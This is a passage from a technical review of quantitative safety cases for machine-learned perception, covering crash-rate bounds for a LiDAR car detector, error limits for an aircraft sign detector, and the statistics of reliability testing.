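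Earlier safety cases did not connect a detector's accuracy to the car's crash rate. Salay and colleagues cite a template with two sample claims, that a car has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector recognises traffic lights in 87 percent of the images that contain them. The template has no argument for how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues had connected the two for a simple case of automated braking in *Self-Driving Car Safety Quantification via Component-Level Analysis*. Salay and colleagues wanted a general method that also accounts for conditions that make perception harder.

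### Hazardous misperception patterns

The method starts from a frame, which is one sensor input together with the component's output, such as a camera image and a list of boxes. A misperception is any frame in which C(x) ≠ T(x), where C(x) is the component's output for input x and T(x) is the correct output. Most misperceptions are harmless. For example, missing a car 80 metres away rarely matters.

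To separate out the dangerous perception errors, Salay and colleagues define a hazard-sensitive scenario (in full, a "hazardous behaviour sensitive scenario") as a stretch of driving in which some action by the car would cause a crash. For example, a car waiting to turn left as another approaches would crash if it set off too soon. They define a misperception pattern as the set of error sequences that would make the car take that action, such as several frames in which it misses the oncoming car or misjudges its speed. The scenario and the pattern together form a hazardous misperception pattern.

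The scenario contains no perception errors, and the pattern contains only what is needed to describe them. Vehicle engineers can therefore analyse how the car moves while perception engineers analyse how the detector fails.

### Dividing up the crash probability

The top-level claim sets a limit on the probability that a randomly chosen frame of driving ends in a crash caused by a misperception. It assumes that everything else in the car works as designed. Let Sᵢ be a hazard-sensitive scenario and Mᵢ its misperception pattern. If the patterns do not overlap, every such crash belongs either to exactly one of them or to a remainder that the analysts did not foresee. Where two patterns do overlap, analysts can make the overlap a separate pattern. The total is then

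P(crash) = P(crash outside all patterns) + Σᵢ P(crash and Mᵢ and Sᵢ).

The chain rule of probability splits each term of the sum into three factors, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(crash and Mᵢ and Sᵢ) = P(crash | Mᵢ, Sᵢ) × P(Mᵢ | Sᵢ) × P(Sᵢ).

Engineers rarely know these probabilities exactly, so they replace each with an upper bound:

P(crash) ≤ residual + Σᵢ (crash rateᵢ × misperception rateᵢ × exposureᵢ).

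The crash rate is the share of scenarios containing the pattern that end in a crash. Engineers can estimate it by inserting errors into simulated drives, or set it to 1 to be cautious. The exposure comes from the vehicle's hazard analysis. Improving the detector normally changes only the misperception rate.

Analysts must also show that the pattern includes every dangerous sequence of errors in its scenario, or the sum will leave out some crashes. To bound the residual, Salay and colleagues suggest using a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes. The bound could be based on the remaining 0.6 percent. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same kinds of situation as human drivers, which is doubtful. A catalogue of human crashes would not lead analysts to look for software that deletes an object's history, as Uber's did in Tempe.

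The misperception rate is an average over easy and difficult conditions, so the next step divides it up:

misperception rateᵢ = Σⱼ P(Mᵢ | Sᵢ, cⱼ) × P(cⱼ | Sᵢ).

Each cⱼ is a condition, such as low light or an oddly shaped vehicle, that affects perception without restricting how the car drives. Analysts can find candidates with CV-HAZOP. One condition is the nominal case, which covers everything the others don't.

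A detector test gives error rates for single frames, but Mᵢ describes sequences. Salay and colleagues convert one into the other with a formula they call a "linking expression". The right formula depends on the cause of the errors. If rain disturbs the measured position of an oncoming car, each frame's error may be independent of the last, whereas an error caused by the car's reflective surface will recur in every frame.

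### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues applied the method to PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in LiDAR point clouds. A LiDAR sensor measures distances with laser light. Their test data came from KITTI, which they describe as recorded on clear summer days in a small city. The car drives at up to 40 km/h (11.11 m/s), and the detector processes 10 frames a second.

In the scenario, the automated car must brake to avoid a stationary car ahead. Comfortable braking at 2.01 m/s² takes 30.7 metres from full speed, and the car should stop 4 metres short, so it has to start braking 34.7 metres away. Stopping takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames.

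The example considers only missed detections. A tracker retains the stopped car between frames and drops it after nine misses in a row. The automated car then stops braking and may accelerate at up to 3.02 m/s². Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to find the worst case, in which an interruption that begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car makes the crash unavoidable if it lasts 0.48 seconds.

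The figures can be checked by hand. At 19.65 metres, the automated car has slowed to about 7.9 m/s. After accelerating for 0.48 seconds, it reaches 9.4 m/s with 15.5 metres left. Braking at its maximum of 2.86 m/s², it needs about 15.4 metres to stop. A car with better brakes could tolerate a longer interruption.

At 10 frames a second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to five frames. The detector therefore has to miss the stopped car at least 9 + 5 = 14 times during the 55 frames. Some sets of 14 or more misses are not dangerous. For example, the tracker can compensate for two separate runs of nine. Salay and colleagues nevertheless set the crash rate to 1.

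If each frame has the same miss probability p and the misses are independent, the binomial distribution gives the linking expression:

P(at least 14 misses in 55 frames) = Σ C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55,

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55.

To estimate p, they selected the KITTI frames that had a car directly ahead, whether moving or not. They tested crowded scenes, with more than 10 objects within 40 metres, separately because they expected more misses there. A test on N frames gives an observed miss rate m, which could be lower than the true rate by luck. They therefore added a margin for a 99 percent confidence interval:

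upper bound = m + 2.58 × √(m(1 − m)/N).

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Observed miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to the misperception rate | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

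The two contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one dangerous sequence for every 10,000 stopped cars. For the exposure, Salay and colleagues assumed a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. The automated car travels 1.11 metres per frame, so the exposure is 1.11/500 = 0.0022. The bound for this pattern is

1 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0022 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame.

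They left the residual unspecified because the example covers only one pattern.

### Why crowded scenes dominate

Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3 percent of driving but contribute 89 percent of the misperception rate, even though the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them than in ordinary scenes. They contribute so much mainly because the sample is small. A miss rate of 0.045 in 67 frames is three misses, so the margin of error is larger than the rate itself. The binomial formula then magnifies the difference between upper bounds. A bound of 0.110 is only 1.6 times as high as one of 0.067, but it makes 14 misses about 180 times as likely.

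The result depends heavily on the sample. By a calculation that is not in the paper, the observed rates without margins would give a misperception rate of 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, and crowded scenes would contribute only 0.6 percent of it. If the team had tested 1,479 crowded frames and found the same miss rate, the final bound would be about nine times lower, with no change to the detector.

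The margin for the crowded scenes is also too small. Salay and colleagues use a normal approximation, which they consider acceptable above 30 samples, but it is inaccurate when there are only three misses. An exact binomial interval gives an upper bound of about 0.154 instead of 0.110, and the final bound becomes roughly 16 times higher.

### From crashes per hour to a limit on misses

Salay and colleagues give their result only per frame. An hour has 36,000 frames at this rate, so their bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame is about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one in 126 hours. Popov and colleagues put the accident rate of an average driver in Germany at about 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 800 times lower. The bound is therefore far too high to support a claim that the car is safe. The car may crash less often than the bound, which includes the sampling margins and counts every possible dangerous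 sequence as a crash.

The same formula can also be used to derive a limit for the detector from a target for the car. Suppose this pattern is allowed to cause at most 10⁻⁵ crashes an hour. The car meets about 80 stopped cars an hour, so it can hit at most one in eight million of them, a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. Solving the binomial formula for p gives about 0.046. The detector could therefore miss the car ahead in up to 4.6 percent of frames, provided that the misses are independent and that 4.6 percent is the upper bound on the miss rate, not just the observed rate.

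The limit is surprisingly high because 14 independent misses are so unlikely. The calculation is also very sensitive to the miss rate, p. Lowering p by about a third, from 6.7 to 4.6 percent, makes a dangerous sequence roughly 90 times rarer.

### When one miss leads to the next

Salay and colleagues say that independence is reasonable for typical cars but not for unusual ones. If a detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it. In the extreme case, it either detects a given car in all 55 frames or in none. The probability of a dangerous sequence then equals the miss rate for a single frame:

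0.973 × 0.067 + 0.043 × 0.110 = 0.070.

This is about 700 times the earlier figure of 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, another comparison the paper does not make. If every stopped car behaved like this, the bound would be between five and six crashes an hour. To meet the target of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the detector could miss only one car in eight million, rather than 4.6 percent of frames.

If there is one stopped car in 10,000 that the detector never sees, this adds 10⁻⁴ to the misperception rate and doubles the bound. It raises the average miss rate by about 0.01 percentage points, whereas the margin for ordinary scenes is 1.5 points. A test like the one on KITTI would almost certainly not reveal an increase that small.

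There is good evidence that misses occur in runs. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains that successful detection is correlated over time because it depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) tested PointPillars on 25,200 frames from another data set and found three misses that could have caused severe collisions. These lasted 17 frames in total, an average of nearly six each. The detector found about 90 percent of objects, and at that rate independent misses would last 1.1 frames on average.

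Much longer runs of misses also occur. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle directly ahead that a detector using both LiDAR and cameras missed for 38 frames, or 19 seconds. That detector missed about 40 percent of cars in the data set, so if its misses were independent, the chance of 38 in a row would be less than one in 10¹⁵. Some of these frames may contain a badly placed box instead of no box, because Kaul and colleagues count a car as missed if no prediction lies within 2 metres of its centre.

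In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a monitor to recognise when a LiDAR detector was missing something. The monitor's accuracy was modest, but it hardly fell when the monitor had to predict misses 1.5 seconds ahead. They suggest this may be partly because errors persist. Within a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car, the detector missed at least one road user in about 15 percent of frames.

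Long runs of missed detections also matter more for safety than the average miss rate. In the simulated car-following tests in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), raising the detection rate for the other vehicle above about 75 percent did not reduce collisions further. The length of the longest gap in detection had a much larger effect.

Salay and colleagues propose separate linking expressions for typical and unusual cars. Developers would then need to know how common unusual cars are and how long the detector misses them. Popov and colleagues avoid this problem by modelling time directly. In their model, the car can temporarily overlook a hazard until it either detects the hazard late or has an accident. For fast driving between junctions, they assume that this lapse lasts 0.8 seconds on average.

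Oboril and colleagues used a simpler approach, treating every frame as a new situation. They calculated one severe crash every 0.4 hours, compared with one every 126 hours from the stopped-car bound. Both studies used PointPillars, but the results are not directly comparable because Oboril and colleagues combined the detector's errors with statistics from German motorways and assumed that every missed vehicle was stationary. They also did not account for a tracker's ability to bridge short gaps in detection. As they point out, their method gives the same error rate for one miss lasting 500 frames as for 100 misses lasting five frames each. They left the duration of errors to future work.

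### Counting only the errors that matter

Developers usually compare detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall over a range of confidence thresholds and averages the result over object classes. It weights all misses equally, so, as Kaul and colleagues note, missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers the score as much as missing one 10 metres ahead on a collision course. They calculated how hard a car would have to brake because of each error and found that 65 to 93 percent of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error.

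Salay and colleagues instead derive what they call risk-aware performance metrics. For each combination of scenario and condition, engineers assemble a test set and calculate

m = (frames with the hazardous error) / (all frames in the test set).

The paper's printed formula counts the frames without the error, but its worked example uses the error rate. For the stopped car, only failing to detect the car directly ahead counts as an error, so a missed cyclist on the pavement doesn't count. The cyclist would count in the metric for another pattern, such as turning across a cycle lane.

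Other researchers have built single safety scores. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use a score that penalises a detector for placing an object farther away than it is or failing to cover its full width. In simulation, this score's correlation with the collision rate had a magnitude of 0.925, compared with 0.699 for mAP. They also retrained an end-to-end driving model to give more weight to the near side of objects. Its collision rate fell from 0.111 to 0.078 percent. Its standard detection score also fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a team selecting models by that score would have rejected the safer one.

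Such scores help developers choose between detectors, but they do not give a crash rate. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) presents a score that penalises missed objects the car could hit, and notes that the score does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding failures to investigate, not for certification. In ISCaP, each metric is a term in the sum for the crash probability, so engineers can calculate how a change in the metric affects that probability.

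The drawback is the amount of data required. With 20 patterns and 10 conditions, a team would need 200 test sets, many of them for rare situations. A single small set can dominate the result, as the 67 crowded frames show.

### Retraining the detector

Developers retrain detectors often, and rewriting the safety case each time would be expensive. In ISCaP, the structure of the argument depends on the task, such as detecting vehicles, and not on the model. So after retraining, the team can run the new model on the same test sets and recalculate the bounds from the new miss rates. The scenarios, exposures and shares of difficult conditions normally stay the same, except when the car drives differently because of its detector's weaknesses, for example by avoiding busy roads.

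The calculation also shows where improvement is worthwhile. Suppose retraining lowers the upper bound for ordinary scenes from 0.067 to 0.050 and leaves the bound for crowded scenes unchanged. The total would fall by only 11 percent, so the team should work on crowded scenes first.

A retrained model can have the same miss rate as the old one and still miss the same car for longer, and this changes the risk. Developers therefore need to check the linking expression after retraining as well, which requires recordings of continuous driving and not just separate frames.

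### Limits and later uses

Salay and colleagues name several gaps besides the independence assumption. They used confidence intervals for some figures but not for others, such as exposure, so the confidence in the final bound is unknown. The method handles exposure only by frequency, not by duration. They also have no complete procedure yet for finding the patterns and conditions, and any difficult condition that nobody has listed stays in the nominal case, where the average can hide it.

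The method has nevertheless influenced later work. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) applied the template and the stopped-car scenario to YOLOv5, a camera-based detector, using varied road images from the BDD100K data set. They grouped the images by weather, type of road, time of day and image quality. They excluded from the operational design domain two groups in which the detector was unreliable, one of them dark images of city streets on clear nights.

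Salvi and colleagues' bound is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame, more than 2,000 times the figure for PointPillars. Most of the difference comes from the calculation. They describe the same tracker and the same 14 misses, but they multiply the miss rate for single images, 0.23, directly by the exposure of 0.0022. This has the same effect as assuming that misses are fully dependent, and under that assumption the figure for PointPillars is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The rate of 0.23 may also include harmless misses, because in a later test on separate images only about 0.5 percent contained a hazardous one. Their monitor for unreliable detections prevented none of these hazardous misses, which they attribute to the limited room for improvement once the worst conditions had been excluded.

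In *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception*, Schleiß, Hagiwara and colleagues (2022) developed a related method for dividing an acceptable risk into numerical targets for the learned components. They split the operational design domain into many small areas and assign more testing to those with more risk. Under this rule, the team in the stopped-car example would have tested more on the crowded scenes.

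## Deriving an error limit for an aircraft's sign detector

The target of 10⁻⁵ crashes an hour for the stopped car was an assumption. Aviation regulators, by contrast, publish a limit for each severity of failure. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when their aircraft is taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. He starts from the limit for a failed warning and derives the share of images in which the system's neural network may miss the sign.

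### A warning for a taxiing crew

*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) analyses an earlier version of this system. A camera on the aircraft films the view ahead, and a neural network searches each image for a "No Entry" sign. A simple rule determines whether there really is a sign by counting the detections in a short series of images. If there is, a controller alerts the crew through the aircraft's warning system. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai analyses only the alert.

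The alert helps keep the crew from entering a one-way taxiway in the wrong direction or rolling onto a road that crosses it. Pilots already look out for these signs and slow down near restricted areas, so the system only adds protection in case something distracts them. Dmitriev and colleagues rated its failure as minor, which allows 10⁻³ failures per flight hour.

The same detector would need stricter engineering in another role. In *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, Schumann assigns a runway sign classifier to development assurance level D, level C, or level A or B, depending on its use. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) explains that failures are minor when the system assists a pilot, and that versions that monitor or operate autonomously need a higher level. The minor rating for pilot assistance holds only if crews watch for signs as carefully with the system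 as without it.

### From flight hours to signs

Engineers divide the limit among the parts of the system using a fault tree, a diagram with an unwanted event at the top and the failures that could cause it underneath, each with its own probability. Dmitriev and colleagues assumed an average flight of four hours, so 10⁻³ per hour comes to 4 × 10⁻³ per flight. They allowed a tenth of this, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, for signs that the detector misses. They also assumed that an aircraft meets two "No Entry" signs per flight, which leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each sign, so the system may fail to report one sign in 5,000.

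Pai keeps these numbers but corrects the tree. The earlier version treated a missing warning as a loss of the alert function. Pai classes it as a malfunction, alongside false alerts, because a warning can also be missing when every part of the system is operating. This matters to designers because a self-test can detect a failed camera, but it can't detect that a working network has missed a sign.

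Pai also moves the counting rule out of the braking controller and into the machine-learning component, so the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ applies to the network and the rule together. Dmitriev and colleagues called the rule "tracking", but it only counts detections and does not follow a sign from one image to the next.

### Insufficient performance in a fault tree

Safety engineers normally put only hardware failures at the bottom of such a tree and leave out programming errors. Pai follows this practice for the conventional software in the controller and the warning system. But he adds the network's insufficient performance as an event with a probability, and acknowledges that this departs from convention.

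His justification is that the network's systematic errors still have a long-run frequency under a given operational profile. A fault tree can use this frequency in the same way as the probability of a hardware failure.

The tree includes a probability of error for the trained network because a test can estimate its error rate, and leaving it out would make the alert look more reliable than it is. Conventional software also fails on particular inputs that arrive unpredictably, but it isn't given a probability because programmers correct the faults they find.

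The aviation committee on machine learning describes its draft standard differently. In their 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, and apply the idea of random failure only to the supporting hardware. They also equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some errors. A model could therefore count as correct and still miss some signs, and developers would still need a method like Pai's to set the threshold.

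### Six detections out of twelve

The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 m/s), the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by up to 6 m/s². It travels 46 metres during the reaction and another 20 metres while braking. The system must detect the sign from at most 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to recognise it. The network examines 12 images in that time, or about ten a second.

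The rule confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. Seven misses therefore prevent the alert. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, and the misses are independent, the binomial distribution gives

P(no alert) = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to 12.

Setting this equal to 2 × 10⁻⁴ gives p ≈ 0.124. Pai specifies a stricter limit of 0.1 to leave a margin. At that rate, the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one missed sign in 20,000, a quarter of what the fault tree allows.

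The permissible miss rate depends on how many detections the rule requires:

| Detections needed to confirm a sign | Misses that prevent the alert | Highest permissible miss rate per image |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 0.172 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.124 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.083 |

These values come from solving the formula exactly. Pai reads slightly higher ones from a graph, 0.177 for five detections and 0.087 for seven.

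Dmitriev and colleagues had required five detections and allowed a miss rate of up to 0.19. They used the Poisson distribution, although they acknowledged that the binomial is more precise. Pai considers their justification for this weak. The choice matters because, for their values, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, twice the limit.

Requiring fewer detections makes the network's task easier but false alerts more likely. Pai leaves these out of his calculation because he assumes the scene contains nothing the network could mistake for a "No Entry" sign. In his fault tree, the allowance for the component covers both missed signs and false confirmations, but he uses all of it for missed signs. He acknowledges the resulting requirements are too optimistic. He also assumes that the camera works normally and that nobody has manipulated the images.

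### From the limit to a test set

Machine-learning engineers usually measure a model's generalisation error, its average loss on data it has not seen before. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a correct answer as 0, this average is the probability of a wrong answer. Pai uses this equivalence to turn the safety limit into machine-learning requirements. The network's generalisation error may be at most 0.124 for images that contain a sign, and its recall in testing must be at least 0.9.

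He adds a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 for each series of 12 images. He gets this by adding one standard deviation to the average number of misses at a miss rate of 0.1, then dividing the sum by 12. It is hard to see how developers could apply this ratio to every series. Three misses out of 12 exceed it, and a network that exactly meets the limit of 0.1 would have three or more misses in about 11 percent of series, even if its misses were independent. The alert would still work in nearly all of these cases.

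To limit the risk of a misleadingly good test result, he uses Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent images,

P(measured and true miss rates differ by more than ε) ≤ δ = 2e^(−2nε²),

which can be rearranged to give the required number of images:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Pai sets ε to half the difference between 0.124 and 0.1, which is 0.012, and δ to 0.001. The result is

n ≥ ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) = 26,393 images, rounded up.

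A network with a true miss rate above 0.112 has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of scoring 0.1 or lower in the test. Even at 0.112, the failure probability from the binomial formula is about half the permitted value.

He chose δ to match the order of magnitude of the alert's limit, 10⁻³ per flight hour. But δ is the chance that the test gives a misleading result, and there is no particular reason for it to equal the frequency of failures in service. If the result is misleading, every aircraft with the system has a worse detector than its developers believe. A stricter δ requires relatively few extra images. Setting it to one in a million would raise the total to about 50,400, while halving ε instead would quadruple the original number to about 106,000.

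Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about how the data are distributed, so it requires more images than most alternatives. Pai notes that a normal approximation could reduce the number of images if its assumptions hold. Both methods require independent samples, but 12 images of the same sign from one approach are not independent. If a team collected 26,393 images from 2,200 approaches, they would contain much less information than the same number of images from separate approaches.

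### Twelve images of the same sign

The binomial formula has the same weakness. All 12 images are taken within 1.2 seconds and show the same sign from almost the same position. If snow covers part of the sign or the sun is behind it, the network may miss it in every image.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), from a joint project of the European aviation regulator and the Swiss company Daedalean, distinguishes two situations. In the first, the network fails on an isolated image, and changing a single pixel might be enough to correct the answer. An error on the next image is then no more likely than usual. In the second, the network had little training data for the conditions, or the conditions are inherently difficult, so one error makes another more likely.

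Even brief difficult conditions can have a large effect. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* gives an example in which a detector finds an object 95 percent of the time and then misses it three times in a row. The chance that the object is still there is 11 percent if the misses are independent, but 87.5 percent if visibility problems persist with a half-life of one time step. These figures imply that three misses in a row are over 50 times as likely when visibility problems persist.

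The same method gives the effect on the sign detector. In every row of the following table, the network misses 10 percent of images on average. The middle row assumes that it misses 55 percent of images that follow a miss and 5 percent of those that follow a detection.

| Relationship between misses | Signs without an alert | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.005% | 0.25 times |
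| A miss makes the next one more likely | 1.5% | 76 times |
| All 12 images give the same result | 10% | 500 times |

Pai accepts that the images are not independent. He replies that he uses the binomial model only to specify requirements. Developers must verify them with real sequences of images, which already include any dependence between misses. He argues that a component that passes this verification will also meet the safety limit.

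This reply works because one of his requirements applies to the sign itself, and the probability that the component fails to confirm a sign must be less than 2 × 10⁻⁴. The per-image limit of 0.1 cannot replace this requirement. A network that misses every image of one sign in ten, and no others, meets the per-image limit but leaves the crew without an alert for 10 percent of signs. A network that always misses the five most distant images of a sign but detects it in the other seven has a miss rate of 42 percent, yet the alert never fails. The per-image limit is therefore a useful target during development, but meeting it is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

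The developers still have to show that the alert works for at least 4,999 signs out of 5,000. To show this with 95 percent confidence, they would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a missing alert. The approaches would also have to represent the airports, weather and light in which crews will use the system. As with the stopped cars, a test of the average miss rate would not reveal rare signs that the network never detects. If the network never detects one sign in 5,000, this uses up the entire allowance but raises the miss rate per image by only 0.02 percentage points, far less than the test's tolerance of 1.2 points. Cima and colleagues recommend examining average errors separately for different parts of the operating conditions.

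### The same method for a catastrophic failure

If a missed sign could cause a catastrophe, for example in an aircraft without a pilot, the limit would be 10⁻⁹ per flight hour instead of 10⁻³. With the same fault tree and the same share of the limit, the detector could miss at most one sign in five billion (2 × 10⁻¹⁰). Solving the binomial formula again gives a permissible miss rate of 0.016 per image. Reducing the network's miss rate per image by a factor of about eight would therefore make the alert a million times more reliable.

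This is an effect of the independence assumption. If all 12 images gave the same result, a miss rate of 0.016 would exceed the limit by a factor of 80 million. The test set would not expose this problem, because it would only measure the miss rate per image. With a required miss rate of 0.013, a tolerance of half the remaining margin and a δ of 10⁻⁹, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 4.8 million independent images, which a large company might be able to collect.

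Pai's reply to the independence objection also helps much less at this level. Verifying the limit directly with 95 percent confidence would take about 15 billion approaches to signs without a missing alert, or 7.5 billion flights with two signs each. Developers would need another argument that misses do not occur together.

A different architecture could lower the performance required of the detector. Pai's system has a single channel, so the failure of any part disables the alert, and he regards this as the most demanding case for the detector. The single channel would also conflict with the FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

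In *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis written with the helicopter manufacturer Leonardo, Dalla Corte (2026) extends this approach to a network that predicts a number instead of detecting an object. He counts a prediction as a failure if its error exceeds a threshold, and proposes limits based on the share of such failures. He leaves the conversion to a failure probability per flight hour for future work.

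In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European regulator EASA asks for performance measures that give a conservative estimate of the probability of failure. A miss rate per image does not meet this condition if developers convert it into a failure probability with a formula that wrongly assumes independence. EASA also warns that estimates of generalisation error are averages, and acknowledges that relating machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis needs further research. For now, it does not accept machine-learning components that contain parts at level A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures.

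## Testing whether the error limit has been met

Pai's sign detector may leave the crew without an alert at one "No Entry" sign in 5,000. The obvious way to check a finished detector against this limit is to taxi towards many signs and count the failures. If the true failure probability is p and the approaches are independent, the chance of completing n approaches without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team should choose n so large that a detector exactly at the limit L would rarely manage this by luck, say with a probability of at most 5 percent:

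(1 − L)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − L) ≈ 3/L.

This is the zero-failure rule, or "rule of three". For L = 2 × 10⁻⁴, it requires about 15,000 approaches without a missing alert. For a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, it requires 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours, which is about 34,000 years of continuous driving for a single car. About 800,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day, would accumulate these hours in a year.

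The 95 percent confidence means that a detector whose error rate exceeds the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. A detector that passes is not necessarily 95 percent likely to meet the limit, because that probability also depends on how likely it was to meet the limit before the test.

The rule often rejects good detectors too. A detector that is twice as good as required still has 1.5 failures in 15,000 approaches on average, so it passes only 22 percent of the time. A team can allow a few failures if it tests for longer:

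| Failures allowed | Approaches required | Chance of passing if twice as good as the limit | Chance of passing if ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 39% | 97% |

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If it extends the test after each failure until the results look good, a bad detector has more than a 5 percent chance of passing.

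### How far testing can go

The rule shows why engineers gave up on testing for the strictest limits long before machine learning. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. One copy on a test bench would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

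Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models as a possible shortcut. These models use the failures that programmers have already found and repaired to predict the failure rate of the repaired program. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement. At ten inputs a second, finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

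Faster testing helps only if there are enough inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, each taking a tenth of a second to test, would need only 1.3 years of testing. Developers can likewise replay recorded images to a detector much faster than a camera took them, but they still need recordings of 15,000 different approaches.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees t₀ failure-free hours, the probability of another t hours without failure is

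t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 without failure. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires observing a billion first. Under the same assumptions, there is a 95 percent probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, where t₀ is the number of failure-free hours observed. This is the same bound that the zero-failure rule gives.

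An observer with good reasons for confidence can start from a stronger belief, but then most of the final confidence comes from those reasons. One such reason could be that the development process has worked before. If all n earlier projects succeeded and the observer knows nothing else about the process, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92 percent, which leaves an 8 percent chance that the next product misses its target. This is a problem for standards that rely on rigorous development instead of a measured failure rate.

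Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Readers have often cited their 1993 paper for a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand, but they say they never proposed one. They also say that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt is now whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers are correct.

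*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, highly recommends probabilistic testing to validate software for systems at SIL 4, the strictest level. According to another part of the standard, however, such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

A limit of one sign in 5,000 is far from these extremes, and a well-funded team could test it. It is harder to decide what counts as one of the 15,000 tests.

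### Frames, encounters and drives

A camera that takes ten images a second produces 15,000 in 25 minutes. If they all show the same taxiway in the same light, a detector that handles the first image will probably handle the rest.

Statisticians can estimate how much information such a sample contains. If N images come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between errors on two images from the same group, the sample is worth about

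N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images. Pai's test set of 26,393 images, collected in approaches of 12 images each, would be worth about 4,100 independent images if ρ is 0.5. If every approach is either all right or all wrong, ρ is 1 and the set is worth only 2,200, the number of approaches.

A test should use the same unit as the error limit. For the sign alert, that unit is one approach to a sign, and for missed pedestrians it is one encounter with a pedestrian. Ghost braking can happen at any time, so a sensible unit is a whole drive, or a stretch of driving long enough to have little in common with the next.

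Even whole approaches may depend on each other. A team that taxis past the same 30 signs 500 times has made 15,000 approaches but has tested only 30 signs. If one sign in every 5,000 has a feature, perhaps an unusual frame, that always prevents the detector from recognising it, the team would have to visit about 15,000 different signs to have a 95 percent chance of finding one.

The team must also know the right answer for each test. Hoss and colleagues treat these reference answers as one of the main parts of a perception test, along with the criteria, metrics and scenarios. The team can get the locations of airport signs from a map, but people have to label the pedestrians in each image. If the labelers overlook one pedestrian in 1,000, the team cannot use their labels to verify a limit of one miss in 5,000. The labelers are also likely to overlook the same people a detector misses, such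 as someone in dark clothing, so the test will not count those misses.

### Weighting errors by the operational profile

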